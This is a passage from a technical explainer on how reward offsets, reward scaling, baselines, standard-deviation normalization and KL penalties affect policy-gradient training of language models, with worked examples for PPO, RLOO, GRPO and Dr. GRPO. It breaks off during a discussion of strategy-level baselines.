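# How Reward Offsets, Reward Scaling and Baselines Change What a Policy Learns

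## Rewards, baselines and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more probable. AI companies use it in the late stages of training language models, where the score, called the reward, may come from a second model that predicts human preferences or from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Someone has to choose the reward values. For example, a correct answer can earn 1 and a wrong one 0, or 1 and −1, or 2 and 1. Training code then usually changes these numbers by subtracting an average, dividing by a measure of their spread, or both.

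These steps can stabilize training without changing its goal, which is how practitioners tend to describe them, but this holds only under some conditions. We need a few terms to state those conditions.

### Policies, episodes and endings

The policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible action. An episode is one complete run of the task, and the return is the sum of its rewards. In CartPole, a standard exercise, the policy moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright and receives a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up, so the return is the number of steps before the pole falls.

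In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) treats one prompt and a language model's response to it as a whole episode. The response has no influence on which prompt comes next, the reward applies to the response as a whole, and there is normally no discounting (counting later rewards for less). One can also divide the episode into steps, where each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action taken in response to the prompt and the text so far. Every reward before the last is then zero. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, prefer to treat the entire response as a single action, since no token in the middle earns a real reward. The two descriptions usually agree, but they differ when someone adds a constant to the reward. A constant added once per response raises every return equally, while a constant added at every token raises the returns of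 long responses more than those of short ones.

An episode terminates when the policy's own action ends it. For a language model, that action is producing the end-of-sequence token, a special token that closes the response. An episode is truncated when something outside the policy ends it, in this case a limit on response length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 for a response that contains the correct final answer and 0 for any other, so a response cut off just before its answer scores the same as a wrong one. Methods that predict future reward have to treat the two endings differently. The standard rule, given in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), is that future reward counts as zero after termination, while after truncation the code uses a prediction of the reward that would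 have followed.

### The policy gradient and the advantage

Most of the algorithms in this area follow one formula, the policy gradient:

∇J = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here J is the expected return, π is the policy, aₜ is the action taken in situation sₜ, and E is an average over episodes that the policy generates. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move the model's parameters to make that action more likely. The advantage, Aₜ, is a single number that multiplies this term. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger magnitude makes the update larger.

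The advantage is the return minus a baseline, which sets the level a return must exceed to count as better than expected. A score of 0.7 is better than expected on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0.2, but worse than expected where it usually gets 0.9. Subtracting any baseline that does not depend on the sampled action leaves the average gradient unchanged (proved in the next section) and can greatly reduce the noise in gradient estimates. Much of the difference between the popular algorithms is in how they obtain this baseline.

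PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, learns it. In the version that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, a value function V trains alongside the policy and predicts the return still to come from each point. In its simplest form the advantage is

Aₜ = Gₜ − V(sₜ)

where Gₜ is the sum of rewards from step t onwards. Most PPO code uses a more general estimate, with a setting λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 it reduces to the formula above, and lower values lean more on the value function's own predictions, which cuts noise at the risk of bias. For language models the trade looks poor: Ahmadian and colleagues tried four values of λ on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, and the reward fell steadily as λ came down from 1.

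PPO also reuses each batch of samples for several updates, so the later updates are slightly off-policy, meaning they learn from samples of an older version of the policy. To keep these updates safe, PPO clips its objective, and the sign of the advantage determines which clipping limit applies. With the common setting of 0.2, a sample with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its action is 20% more likely than it was at sampling time, and a sample with a negative advantage stops once its action is 20% less likely.

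For a language model, the value function is typically another network about as large as the policy, and it must be trained to make a prediction at every token using a score that is given only at the last one. Three methods need less compute because they do without a value function. They sample a group of G responses to the same prompt, with rewards r₁ to r_G, and compare the responses with each other.

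RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which Ahmadian and colleagues applied to language models, uses the mean of the other samples as the baseline:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other G − 1 rewards) / (G − 1)

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Dr. GRPO, the amendment that Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed, keeps the subtraction and drops the division:

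Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r)

RLOO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO all give every token in a response the same advantage. RLOO and Dr. GRPO are nearly the same, since Lambert shows that multiplying the Dr. GRPO advantage by G/(G − 1), where G is the group size, gives exactly the RLOO advantage. For a group of eight, the factor is 8/7. GRPO differs more because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes from prompt to prompt.

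### Where each adjustment enters

In each training step, a scorer produces rewards, the code turns them into advantages, and the advantages then weight the loss, which the optimizer reduces by changing the model's parameters.

Three adjustments change the reward itself. A reward offset adds a constant c to every reward, for example changing rewards of 0 and 1 to 1 and 2. Reward scaling multiplies every reward by a positive number or divides it by a measured spread. Reward centering subtracts an average reward from every reward. All later computations use the altered reward, including the value function if there is one.

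The code subtracts a baseline one stage later, when it computes the advantage, and leaves the reward unchanged. With one reward per response, centering and subtracting a baseline can be the same calculation. For example, Ahmadian and colleagues describe a simple baseline, the moving average of all rewards so far in training, that would work equally well for centering. The two methods differ when every step has a reward, because centering subtracts the average at each step and so subtracts more in total from a longer episode.

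Dividing by the standard deviation is also part of computing the advantage. The standard deviation can be taken over each prompt's group of responses, as in GRPO, or over the whole batch, in which case every prompt shares one divisor. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) recommend subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation.

GRPO as published divides each response's contribution to the loss by its number of tokens, and Dr. GRPO replaces that count with a constant. The five open-source PPO implementations that Liu, Chen and colleagues inspected also normalized the loss by response length, although the PPO objective as they write it does not.

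### The KL penalty

A policy that does nothing but chase reward can drift a long way from the model it started as. That is a particular worry with a learned reward model, whose scores are reliable only on text like the text it was trained on. The usual restraint is a charge for moving away from a fixed reference policy π₀, most often a copy of the model from before this stage of training. The objective becomes

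maximize E[ R(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

with x the prompt, y the response, R the return and β the strength of the charge. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree. To get a feel for the size, take β = 0.04. A response that the policy has made twice as probable as it was under the reference then costs 0.04 × log 2, or about 0.028, against a gap of 1 between right and wrong. What matters is β measured against the scale of the reward that training actually uses, the effective KL strength, and a later section works out which policy the whole objective favours.

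The KL penalty can be part of the reward or a separate term in the loss. In PPO for language models, each token's reward is −β times its log-ratio, and the last token's reward also includes the score for the response. RLOO sums the token penalties over the response and subtracts the total from the score. In both methods, the baseline applies to the reward with the penalty included. GRPO adds the penalty directly to the loss to avoid complicating the advantage, so dividing the rewards by their standard deviation rescales the reward term but not the penalty.

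Shen and colleagues describe the two placements of the penalty as playing the same role, which is fair as a statement of intent, but the gradients differ. Changing the policy affects the divergence by changing both the log-ratio of each sampled response and the probability of sampling it. Automatic differentiation of a penalty in the loss captures only the first effect. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that when the penalty is the plain log-ratio, the gradient from this effect averages to zero, so such a penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. GRPO uses a different estimate of the divergence, with an extra term meant only to reduce variance, and the restraint comes entirely from that term. For a single choice, its gradient is that of KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence with the two policies swapped. This still pulls the policy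 towards the reference, but when there is also a reward, training settles on a different policy from the one the written objective specifies.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested two estimates of the KL penalty, each placed in either the reward or the loss, by training language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Training was stable with the plain log-ratio in the reward, the only one of the four configurations with an unbiased gradient, but unstable at several values of β with the log-ratio in the loss. GRPO's estimate was stable in the loss, its usual place in GRPO, but training collapsed when they moved it to the reward. A biased gradient evidently doesn't always make training unstable, although the unbiased configuration produced better models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain.

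Lambert notes that KL penalties have become less common with the move to rewards from rules that check answers, and that many reasoning setups omit them. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty coefficient β to 0.04, but Liu, Chen and colleagues set it to 0, arguing that such rules stay accurate as the policy drifts.

### A worked example

If one of eight responses to a prompt is correct, and correct responses get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125. The standard deviation, dividing by the group size G as Shen and colleagues do, is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, or 0.331. GRPO therefore gives the correct response an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65 and each wrong one −0.125 / 0.331 ≈ −0.38. (Code that computes the standard deviation with G − 1, here 7, gets +2.47 and −0.35.) If four of the eight are correct, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5,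 and the advantages are +1 and −1.

Changing the rewards from 0 and 1 to −1 and +1 scales them by 2 and then offsets them by −1. Each cell below gives the number that multiplies the gradient for a correct response, then for a wrong one.

| Method | 0/1, one correct | 0/1, four correct | −1/+1, one correct | −1/+1, four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 |
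| RLOO | +1.00 / −0.14 | +0.57 / −0.57 | +2.00 / −0.29 | +1.14 / −1.14 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.875 / −0.125 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.75 / −0.25 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| GRPO | +2.65 / −0.38 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +1.00 / −1.00 |

The GRPO row is the same under both labellings because subtracting the mean removes the offset and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. In the RLOO and Dr. GRPO rows, the baseline removes the offset but not the scale, so every entry doubles. With no baseline, a wrong answer contributes nothing to the update under 0/1 rewards, while under −1/+1 rewards training makes it less likely. Under rewards of 1 and 2, training would push its probability up, half as hard as for a correct answer. These differences cancel on average over many samples, but not within any one batch.

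The columns also differ in how much weight a rare success gets. A lone correct response gets 1.75 times the weight of a correct response in the half-solved group under Dr. GRPO, and 2.65 times under GRPO. If all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong, every centered reward is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, whatever the labels.

### Three views

Published recipes differ in which of these steps they keep. Liu, Liu and colleagues note that GRPO normalizes within the group, the rival method REINFORCE++ normalizes across the batch, and Dr. GRPO drops the standard deviation. They attribute much of the disagreement to differences in experimental settings, training data and starting models. Some of it also comes from different views of what the steps do.

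On the neutral view, offsets, scaling and baselines change the noise and step size of training but not its target policy. On the path-changing view, the target is also unchanged, but these choices affect which policy training actually reaches, because it takes a limited number of noisy steps. On the objective-changing view, some operations, including standard-deviation division and length normalization, make training maximize something other than the expected reward.

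## The case that these choices are neutral

The argument that these choices are neutral starts from a short, undisputed algebraic result about baselines. Its defenders can also cite results about which policies are optimal, and a series of experiments in which changing the normalization made little difference to the trained model.

### Why a baseline drops out on average

Suppose the code subtracts a number b from the reward of every response y to a prompt. The expected policy gradient then changes by

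−b Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = −b Σ ∇π(y) = −b ∇ Σ π(y) = −b ∇(1) = 0

where the sums run over all possible responses. The first step uses the identity ∇ log π = ∇π / π. The last holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the model's parameters are. An equal push on every response has nowhere to go, since one probability can rise only if another falls.

The proof works for any baseline b that does not depend on which response the policy sampled. The baseline can differ between prompts, be predicted by a network, or be random. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states the condition as independence between the baseline and the response. RLOO meets this condition because its baseline averages only the rewards of the other responses, and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) derives RLOO's unbiasedness from that independence.

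Adding a constant to every reward is the same as subtracting a negative baseline, so changing rewards of 0 and 1 to 1 and 2 also leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Take a policy with one parameter, the log-odds of answering correctly, that currently answers correctly 20% of the time. Its ∇ log π is 0.8 for a correct answer and −0.2 for a wrong one. When correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the expected gradient is 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.16. When they earn 2 and 1, it is 0.2 × 2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 × 0.2, which is also 0.16. The effects of the extra reward on correct and wrong answers cancel on average. Rewards of +1 and −1 double the expected gradient to 0.32 because the gap between the two rewards has doubled.

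The group mean in GRPO and Dr. GRPO breaks the independence condition slightly, because it includes the response's own reward. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, show that this changes only the length of the expected gradient. The advantage splits into two parts:

rᵢ − mean(r) = (1 − 1/G) rᵢ − (1/G) × (sum of the other G − 1 rewards)

The other responses are independent of response i, so their share of the baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. Response i's own share scales it by (G − 1)/G, the same factor that separates Dr. GRPO from RLOO. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) points out that the learning rate can absorb a constant factor like this. With the popular Adam optimizer, the overall size of the gradient also has little effect on the updates.

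Group centering cancels an offset in every batch, not only on average, because adding c to the reward of every response to a prompt also raises the group mean by c. This holds even if the offset differs between prompts, for example because the checker for one subject gives higher scores than the checker for another.

### Offsets and scaling over many steps

Many tasks give a reward at every step. Suppose we replace each reward r with a·r + c, where a is positive. In an episode of exactly H steps without discounting, the return R becomes

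aR + cH

In a task that never ends, we need a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The return then becomes

aR + c/(1 − γ)

The added term is the same for every policy in both cases, so the ranking of policies does not change. This relies on H being fixed. If the policy can influence when the episode ends, cH differs between policies, and a later section covers that case.

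### Reward centering

An unchanged ranking does not mean that an algorithm will find the top policy as easily as before. In tasks that never end, a constant in the rewards can be a real nuisance. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, proposed subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from every reward. They justify this by splitting the discounted value of a state s, meaning the discounted return the policy can expect from there:

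v(s) = r̄/(1 − γ) + ṽ(s) + e(s)

Here r̄ is the policy's average reward per step. The differential value ṽ(s) is how much more reward than average the policy collects starting from s, and e(s) is an error that goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The term r̄/(1 − γ) is the same in every state, so it doesn't help in choosing between actions. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and a learned value function has to fit this term before it can resolve the small differences between states.

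Their example has three states, A, B and C, visited in a loop. Moving from A to B earns 3 and the other moves earn nothing, so the average reward is 1.

| γ | Ordinary values of A, B, C | Centered values of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 11.07, 8.97, 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 101.01, 98.99, 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

The differential values are 1, −1 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the states' values differ by at most about 2, on top of a constant of 100. A 2% estimation error could hide that difference completely. The centered values barely change as γ rises.

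Naik and colleagues then tested centering with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. In one task, an agent decides which jobs to admit to a limited number of servers and earns more for high-priority jobs. At γ = 0.999, the learned values reached about 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it. Performance got worse at high discount factors only without centering. With centering, it kept improving up to γ = 1 over a wide range of settings. They also added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward, which didn't change the best policy. The uncentered learner still behaved quite differently across the five versions, while the centered learner behaved much the same on each.

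A γ close to 1 is desirable because a low γ can make an agent pass up larger rewards that come later. In an example from *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019), the agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps, and it takes the smaller reward when γ is low. Above some critical value of γ, the best discounted policy also earns the highest average reward, but that value depends on the task and nobody knows it in advance. Most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1, so removing the large constant makes the useful range easier to reach.

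The result is stated for continuing problems, which never end, because centering can change which policies are best in a task that does end. *Reward Centering* gives the example of a grid where the agent receives a reward of −1 on every step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. The average reward is −1, so centering makes every reward 0, and wandering forever becomes as good as reaching the goal.

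Naik and colleagues also tried centering with neural networks, and later studies looked at how best to estimate the average reward with them. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested several methods, including a running mean of observed rewards and an estimate based on the errors in the value function's predictions. The error-based estimate should in theory work better when the data come from a different policy, but according to *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025), the running mean can do just as well in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) finds that the error-based estimate can become unstable in deeper settings, and proposes computing the errors differently to reduce the instability.

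### Standard-deviation division as a step size

The baseline proof covers subtraction, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The best argument that this division is neutral is that it only sets a step size for each prompt.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) derives the expected GRPO update for 0/1 rewards. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, and the code uses the exact value of p, the expected update for that prompt is the ordinary gradient divided by √(p(1 − p)). The divisor is positive, so the update still points towards more correct answers on that prompt. A policy that is best on every prompt is also best under any positive weighting of the prompts. The weights matter only when the model has to give up success on one prompt to gain it on another, and the argument that these choices change the objective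 starts from that case.

Ge and colleagues also argue that this is a sensible step size. The reward variance p(1 − p) limits how sharply the objective for a prompt can curve, and smaller steps are safer where the curvature is high. They prove a better convergence bound for GRPO than for the same method without the division when the reward standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. A prompt that the model solves 20% or 80% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.4. They assume a simplified policy, exact gradients, one correct answer per question and no interference between prompts, so the proof explains why division might help but doesn't guarantee that it will in a real model.

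### Experiments that found little difference

If the choice of normalization only affects step sizes, models trained with different normalizations should perform about equally well. Several groups have tested this.

*Magistral* (2025), a report on the first reasoning model from the French AI company Mistral, compared dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the minibatch, dividing by that of the group, and not dividing. Earlier studies had noted that group-level division can give too much weight to easy or hard questions, but Mistral saw no significant effect on evaluation scores or on how fast responses grew longer. It then chose minibatch normalization for its other experiments. Its training used no KL penalty and dropped groups whose responses all had the same reward. The report does not state the size of the model in this comparison, so it is hard to know how far the finding extends.

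The largest test is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with rewards of +1 and −1 and no KL penalty. They fitted a curve to the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems to estimate how efficiently each method uses computing power and the ceiling its pass rate approaches. In runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, group-level division, batch-level division and no division performed similarly. These runs could detect larger effects, since computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

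Khatri and colleagues used batch-level division in their final recipe, ScaleRL, and then ran it for 16,000 GPU-hours with one choice at a time switched back. Returning to group-level division changed the ceiling by no more than their error margin of 0.02, which they had estimated from three repeated runs. The other reversals, including the one for numerical precision, also kept the ceiling within this margin, though efficiency varied between the versions. Part of the explanation may therefore be that the finished recipe tolerates changes in general.

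In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a small model with 1 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each run lasted 80 steps with groups of eight, and each of the four variants had two random seeds. The first variant replaced length normalization with a constant. The second, Dr. GRPO, also dropped the standard deviation, and the third dropped the baseline as well. The fourth divided by the group mean. The variants' average accuracies ranged from 0.497 to 0.537, while two seeds of the same variant differed by 0.002 to 0.018. Dr. GRPO scored 0.529 and 0.544, compared with 0.526 for one seed of standard GRPO.

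Hou concludes that the differences between variants are within seed noise. That is fair for Dr. GRPO's lead over standard GRPO, but the full range across variants, 0.040, is more than twice the largest gap between seeds. With two seeds per variant, the experiment can rule out large differences but little else. Accuracy was also still rising when the runs stopped.

Hou's paper includes a more direct test of offsets and scaling. If the checker reverses its verdict at random 10% of the time, the expected reward is 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one. This is the same as scaling the original rewards by 0.8 and adding 0.1, so the best policy should not change. Training with the accurate checker raised test accuracy from 0.183 to 0.444. With the faulty checker, two seeds reached 0.421 and 0.459, or 91% and 106% of that gain. A checker that scored only the format of the answer, and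 so ranked responses differently, produced 16% to 30% of the gain.

GRPO's division does not cancel the factor of 0.8 exactly, although Hou says it does. Random reversals add variance, so the divisor doesn't shrink along with the signal. At a success rate of 0.2, reversing 10% of verdicts raises the standard deviation, which is the divisor, from 0.40 to about 0.44. The result is probably explained more by Adam being insensitive to the size of the gradient. At a 30% reversal rate, where the added noise is much larger, the two seeds kept 61% and 83% of the gain on a separate validation set.

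Two further tests from 2026 help explain when to expect a null result. Ge and colleagues trained models on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. With 1.5 billion parameters, group-level division beat both batch-level division and no division. The gap opened in the middle of training, when reward variance had come to differ widely between prompts. The three methods were statistically indistinguishable with 7 billion parameters.

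Wei and colleagues compared GRPO with and without division by the group standard deviation on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged figure run. Every episode had a fixed length of 5, 25 or 200 steps, and scores ranged from 0 to 1. The average scores with and without division were within 0.003 of each other at every batch size, except on the 25-step pendulum. On that task, the 95th percentile of the group standard deviations was 22 times the 5th percentile early in training and 657 times later. The ratio stayed at around 3 or less on the 200-step pendulum and the running task.

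Dividing by the standard deviation has little effect when it is similar across groups, which accounts for many of the null results on mathematics. With 0/1 rewards and at most sixteen responses per group, a group with both right and wrong answers has a standard deviation between 0.24 and 0.5, so division can change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of only about two. Continuous scores have no such minimum. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, which produce the same advantages after division as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The paper also compared training with and without division on open-ended tasks with graded scores. The two versions behaved alike at first, but the one without division then improved faster and reached a higher peak. This was a single diagnostic run, so the size of the gap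 is uncertain, but a null result with 0/1 rewards can't be assumed to hold for graded ones.

### Conditions for neutrality

The full argument that offsets, scaling and baselines leave the goal of training alone needs several conditions:

- Every episode has the same length, or the task never ends. Otherwise an offset at each step pays the policy to make episodes longer or shorter.
- The samples come from the current policy. The baseline proof weights each response by its current probability, and with samples from an older policy the sum is no longer exactly zero unless the code corrects for the difference.
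- The offset is equal for all responses to a prompt. A bonus that only some responses receive is a new reward.
- A response's reward does not depend on the other responses in its group. The proof for the group mean treats the other rewards as independent of response i, and a bonus for being different from the rest of the group violates this. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates that, with such a bonus and groups of four, standard-deviation division moves the point where training settles from 0.875 to 0.686. A trained model with 9 billion parameters settled at 0.695.
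- The objective contains nothing that competes with the reward, such as a KL penalty or a second reward. An offset shared by all responses still cancels under a KL penalty, but scaling the reward changes the balance between the two.
- Training runs to convergence. With a limited number of noisy steps, two methods with the same destination can stop in different places.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a theoretical counterpart to the condition on competing terms by working out which changes to a reward function leave behaviour the same. If a policy always takes the best action, any change that preserves which actions are best does not affect its behaviour. Policies that favour better actions to a degree set by a fixed temperature are more sensitive. In a task that never ends, a constant offset still does not affect them, but doubling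 every reward generally makes them choose the better actions more often.

### What accuracy leaves out

The baseline proof is stronger evidence about unmeasured behaviour than any of the experiments. It shows that the expected gradient is the same with or without a baseline in every parameter of the model, so at any given point in training the expected push on the model's tone, honesty or verbosity is the same too. The result about optimal policies is weaker. If many policies answer every question correctly, an offset leaves all of them optimal, but the result doesn't determine which one training will reach.

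A null result on mathematics accuracy shows only that two training methods produced models that solve about equally many problems. The models may still differ in anything the checker does not score. Mistral also measured response length. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found a difference in another behaviour. Dropping the standard deviation raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores for expressing its own uncertainty faithfully by 0.06 on average.

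*GDPO* (2026) reports a more extreme case, from training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 30.18% with standard-deviation division and 29.26% without it, which on its own would look like another null result. But the share of responses in the correct format was 76.33% with division and 0% without. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the two rewards put the experiment outside the conditions for neutrality.

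## The case that they change which policy training reaches

The baseline proof shows that, in a single step from a given policy, the gradient averaged over all possible samples is the same with any baseline. But training takes thousands of steps, each based on a few samples, and each step changes the policy that generates the next samples. If an early batch contains none of the best responses, the update may make them rarer, and the next batch is then less likely to contain one. A baseline affects how much an unlucky batch changes the policy, so it can affect which policy training reaches, even though it doesn't change the average gradient for a given policy.

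### Committal behaviour

Chung, Thomas and colleagues demonstrated this in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) on a bandit, a task with a single decision whose options are called arms. The three arms always give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy keeps a score for each arm and chooses each arm with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. At the start, it picks the best arm 0.6% of the time and the worst arm 88%.

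They trained it with the natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes and not by how much the parameters change. In this bandit, an update changes only the score of the sampled arm a:

score(a) ← score(a) + α (r(a) − b) / π(a)

where α is the step size and b the baseline. Dividing by π(a) makes the step larger for arms that the policy rarely samples.

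Baselines are usually justified by their effect on variance, so Chung and colleagues compared two baselines that give the same gradient variance. They used b* + ½ and b* − ½, where b* is the baseline that minimizes the variance. The two match because variance is quadratic in the baseline and lowest at b*. With the lower baseline, the policy quickly became almost deterministic, and some of the 15 runs settled on the 0.7 arm. With the higher one, every run reached the best arm, though sometimes more slowly. Some runs that used b* itself also settled on the 0.7 arm.

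A single update shows why. Suppose the policy picks the three arms with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the step size is 0.4. If it samples the arm with reward 0.7, which has probability 0.8, a baseline of 0.2 raises that arm's score by 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.25, and its probability rises from 80% to 83.7%. A baseline of 0.85 instead lowers the score by 0.075, and the probability falls to 78.8%. The table gives the probability of the best arm, initially 10%, after each possible sample.

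| Arm sampled | Chance of this sample | Best arm afterwards, b = 0.2 | Best arm afterwards, b = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 | 10% | 73.2% | 16.8% |
| Pays 0.7 | 80% | 8.1% | 10.6% |
| Pays 0 | 10% | 10.6% | 11.1% |

The average change in an arm's score is α(r(a) − b), because dividing by π(a) cancels the chance of sampling the arm. On average, the baseline therefore shifts all three scores equally, and an equal shift doesn't change the probabilities. But individual steps with the low baseline vary widely: four in five make the best arm less likely, and one in ten makes it much more likely. The best arm's average probability after one step is higher with the low baseline, 14.9% against 11.3%, but most runs don't get that one-in-ten step.

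With a low baseline, the policy reinforces whatever action it has just taken, even a poor one, and becomes more likely to repeat it. Chung and colleagues call this "committal behaviour". A high baseline makes the policy less likely to repeat its last action, so it keeps trying alternatives for longer.

They also proved that the natural policy gradient with the minimum-variance baseline can converge to a suboptimal arm with positive probability. For the policy in the table, that baseline is about 0.51, which is below the second-best arm's reward of 0.7, so sampling that arm still reinforces it. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 leads to the best arm with probability 1, despite the higher variance, because every possible sample makes the best arm more likely, as in the right-hand column. Choosing such a baseline requires roughly knowing the rewards of the two best arms, so the theorem is more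 useful as a counterexample to the variance explanation than as a way to choose baselines.

A reward offset alone can cause the same failure. In a simpler bandit with rewards of 1 and 0, Chung and colleagues used a fixed baseline of −1, which is equivalent to changing the rewards to 2 and 1 and using no baseline. They did 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. At the smallest step size, 5% of runs converged to the worse arm, compared with 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

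Their last experiment used a task with many steps, set in a grid of four rooms. The rooms next to the start had goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the furthest room had a goal worth 1. Low baselines again made the policy deterministic sooner. With the baseline set 1 below the minimum-variance value, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Runs with higher baselines earned more reward but did not fully converge to the best policy either.

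### The committal rate

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) explains these results with a measure called the committal rate. Suppose a run samples the same arm at every step. The committal rate is the largest exponent k for which the combined probability of the other arms shrinks at least as fast as 1/tᵏ, where t is the number of steps.

The highest safe rate is 1. If the chance of sampling another arm at step t is 1/(t + 1), the chance of never sampling one in T steps is 1/(T + 1), which goes to zero, so every run eventually tries another arm. If the chance at step t is 1/(t + 1)², about half of all runs never do.

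With positive rewards and no baseline, the natural policy gradient has an infinite committal rate. Each time the policy picks an arm, the update adds at least a fixed amount to that arm's score, so if it keeps picking the same arm, the other arms' probabilities shrink exponentially. Subtracting the value baseline, which is the policy's expected reward, lowers the rate to exactly 1. If rewards are between 0 and 1, a policy that picks one arm 99% of the time has an expected reward within 0.01 of that arm's reward. The arm's advantage, which is its reward minus the baseline, is then at most 0.01, so picking it again hardly reinforces it.

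Mei and colleagues proved that with the value baseline, the natural policy gradient reaches the best arm with probability 1, and that the expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so lower variance can't be the reason the baseline works.

A policy that eventually reaches the best arm can still take a very long time to get there. In one simulation with 20 arms, the best arm had a mean reward of 0.97, the second-best had 0.95, and the policy initially chose the second-best arm 88% of the time. With very noisy rewards, it took about 8 million updates to move away from that arm. The proof also uses the policy's exact expected reward, which real training code has to estimate.

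### From bandits to language models

It is uncertain how much of this applies to large models. The proofs assume a separate score for each action, whereas in a language model an update on one prompt also changes the answers to others, which could make a rare good response more or less likely. Language models are also rarely trained with the natural policy gradient. For the ordinary policy gradient, Chung and colleagues proved that the policy converges to the better arm of a two-armed bandit, but in their simulations a negative baseline could still leave it stuck near the worse arm.

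With the common clipping setting of 0.2, a response with probability 1% can rise only to 1.2% before a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient, while one at 80% can rise to 96%. Clipping therefore prevents the large jump in the first row of the table but barely limits the reinforcement of a response that is already common. The limit resets with each new batch, so probability can still concentrate on one response gradually.

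Group centering probably protects against the worst of these failures. The group mean estimates the policy's expected reward on the prompt, so it works much like the value baseline. A group of identical responses therefore reinforces nothing. The risk is greater with uncentered rewards or one constant baseline for all prompts.

In *One Offset, Two Directions*, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026) come close to testing the baseline in isolation for language models. They had an 8-billion-parameter model propose four solution strategies for each mathematics problem and write eight responses under each strategy. The standard baseline is the mean of all 32 rewards, but they moved each strategy's baseline by λ times the difference between that strategy's mean and the overall mean. As long as the strategy stays in the prompt, the argument for the group mean also applies here, so before division by the standard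 deviation, the adjustment should change only the length of the expected gradient.

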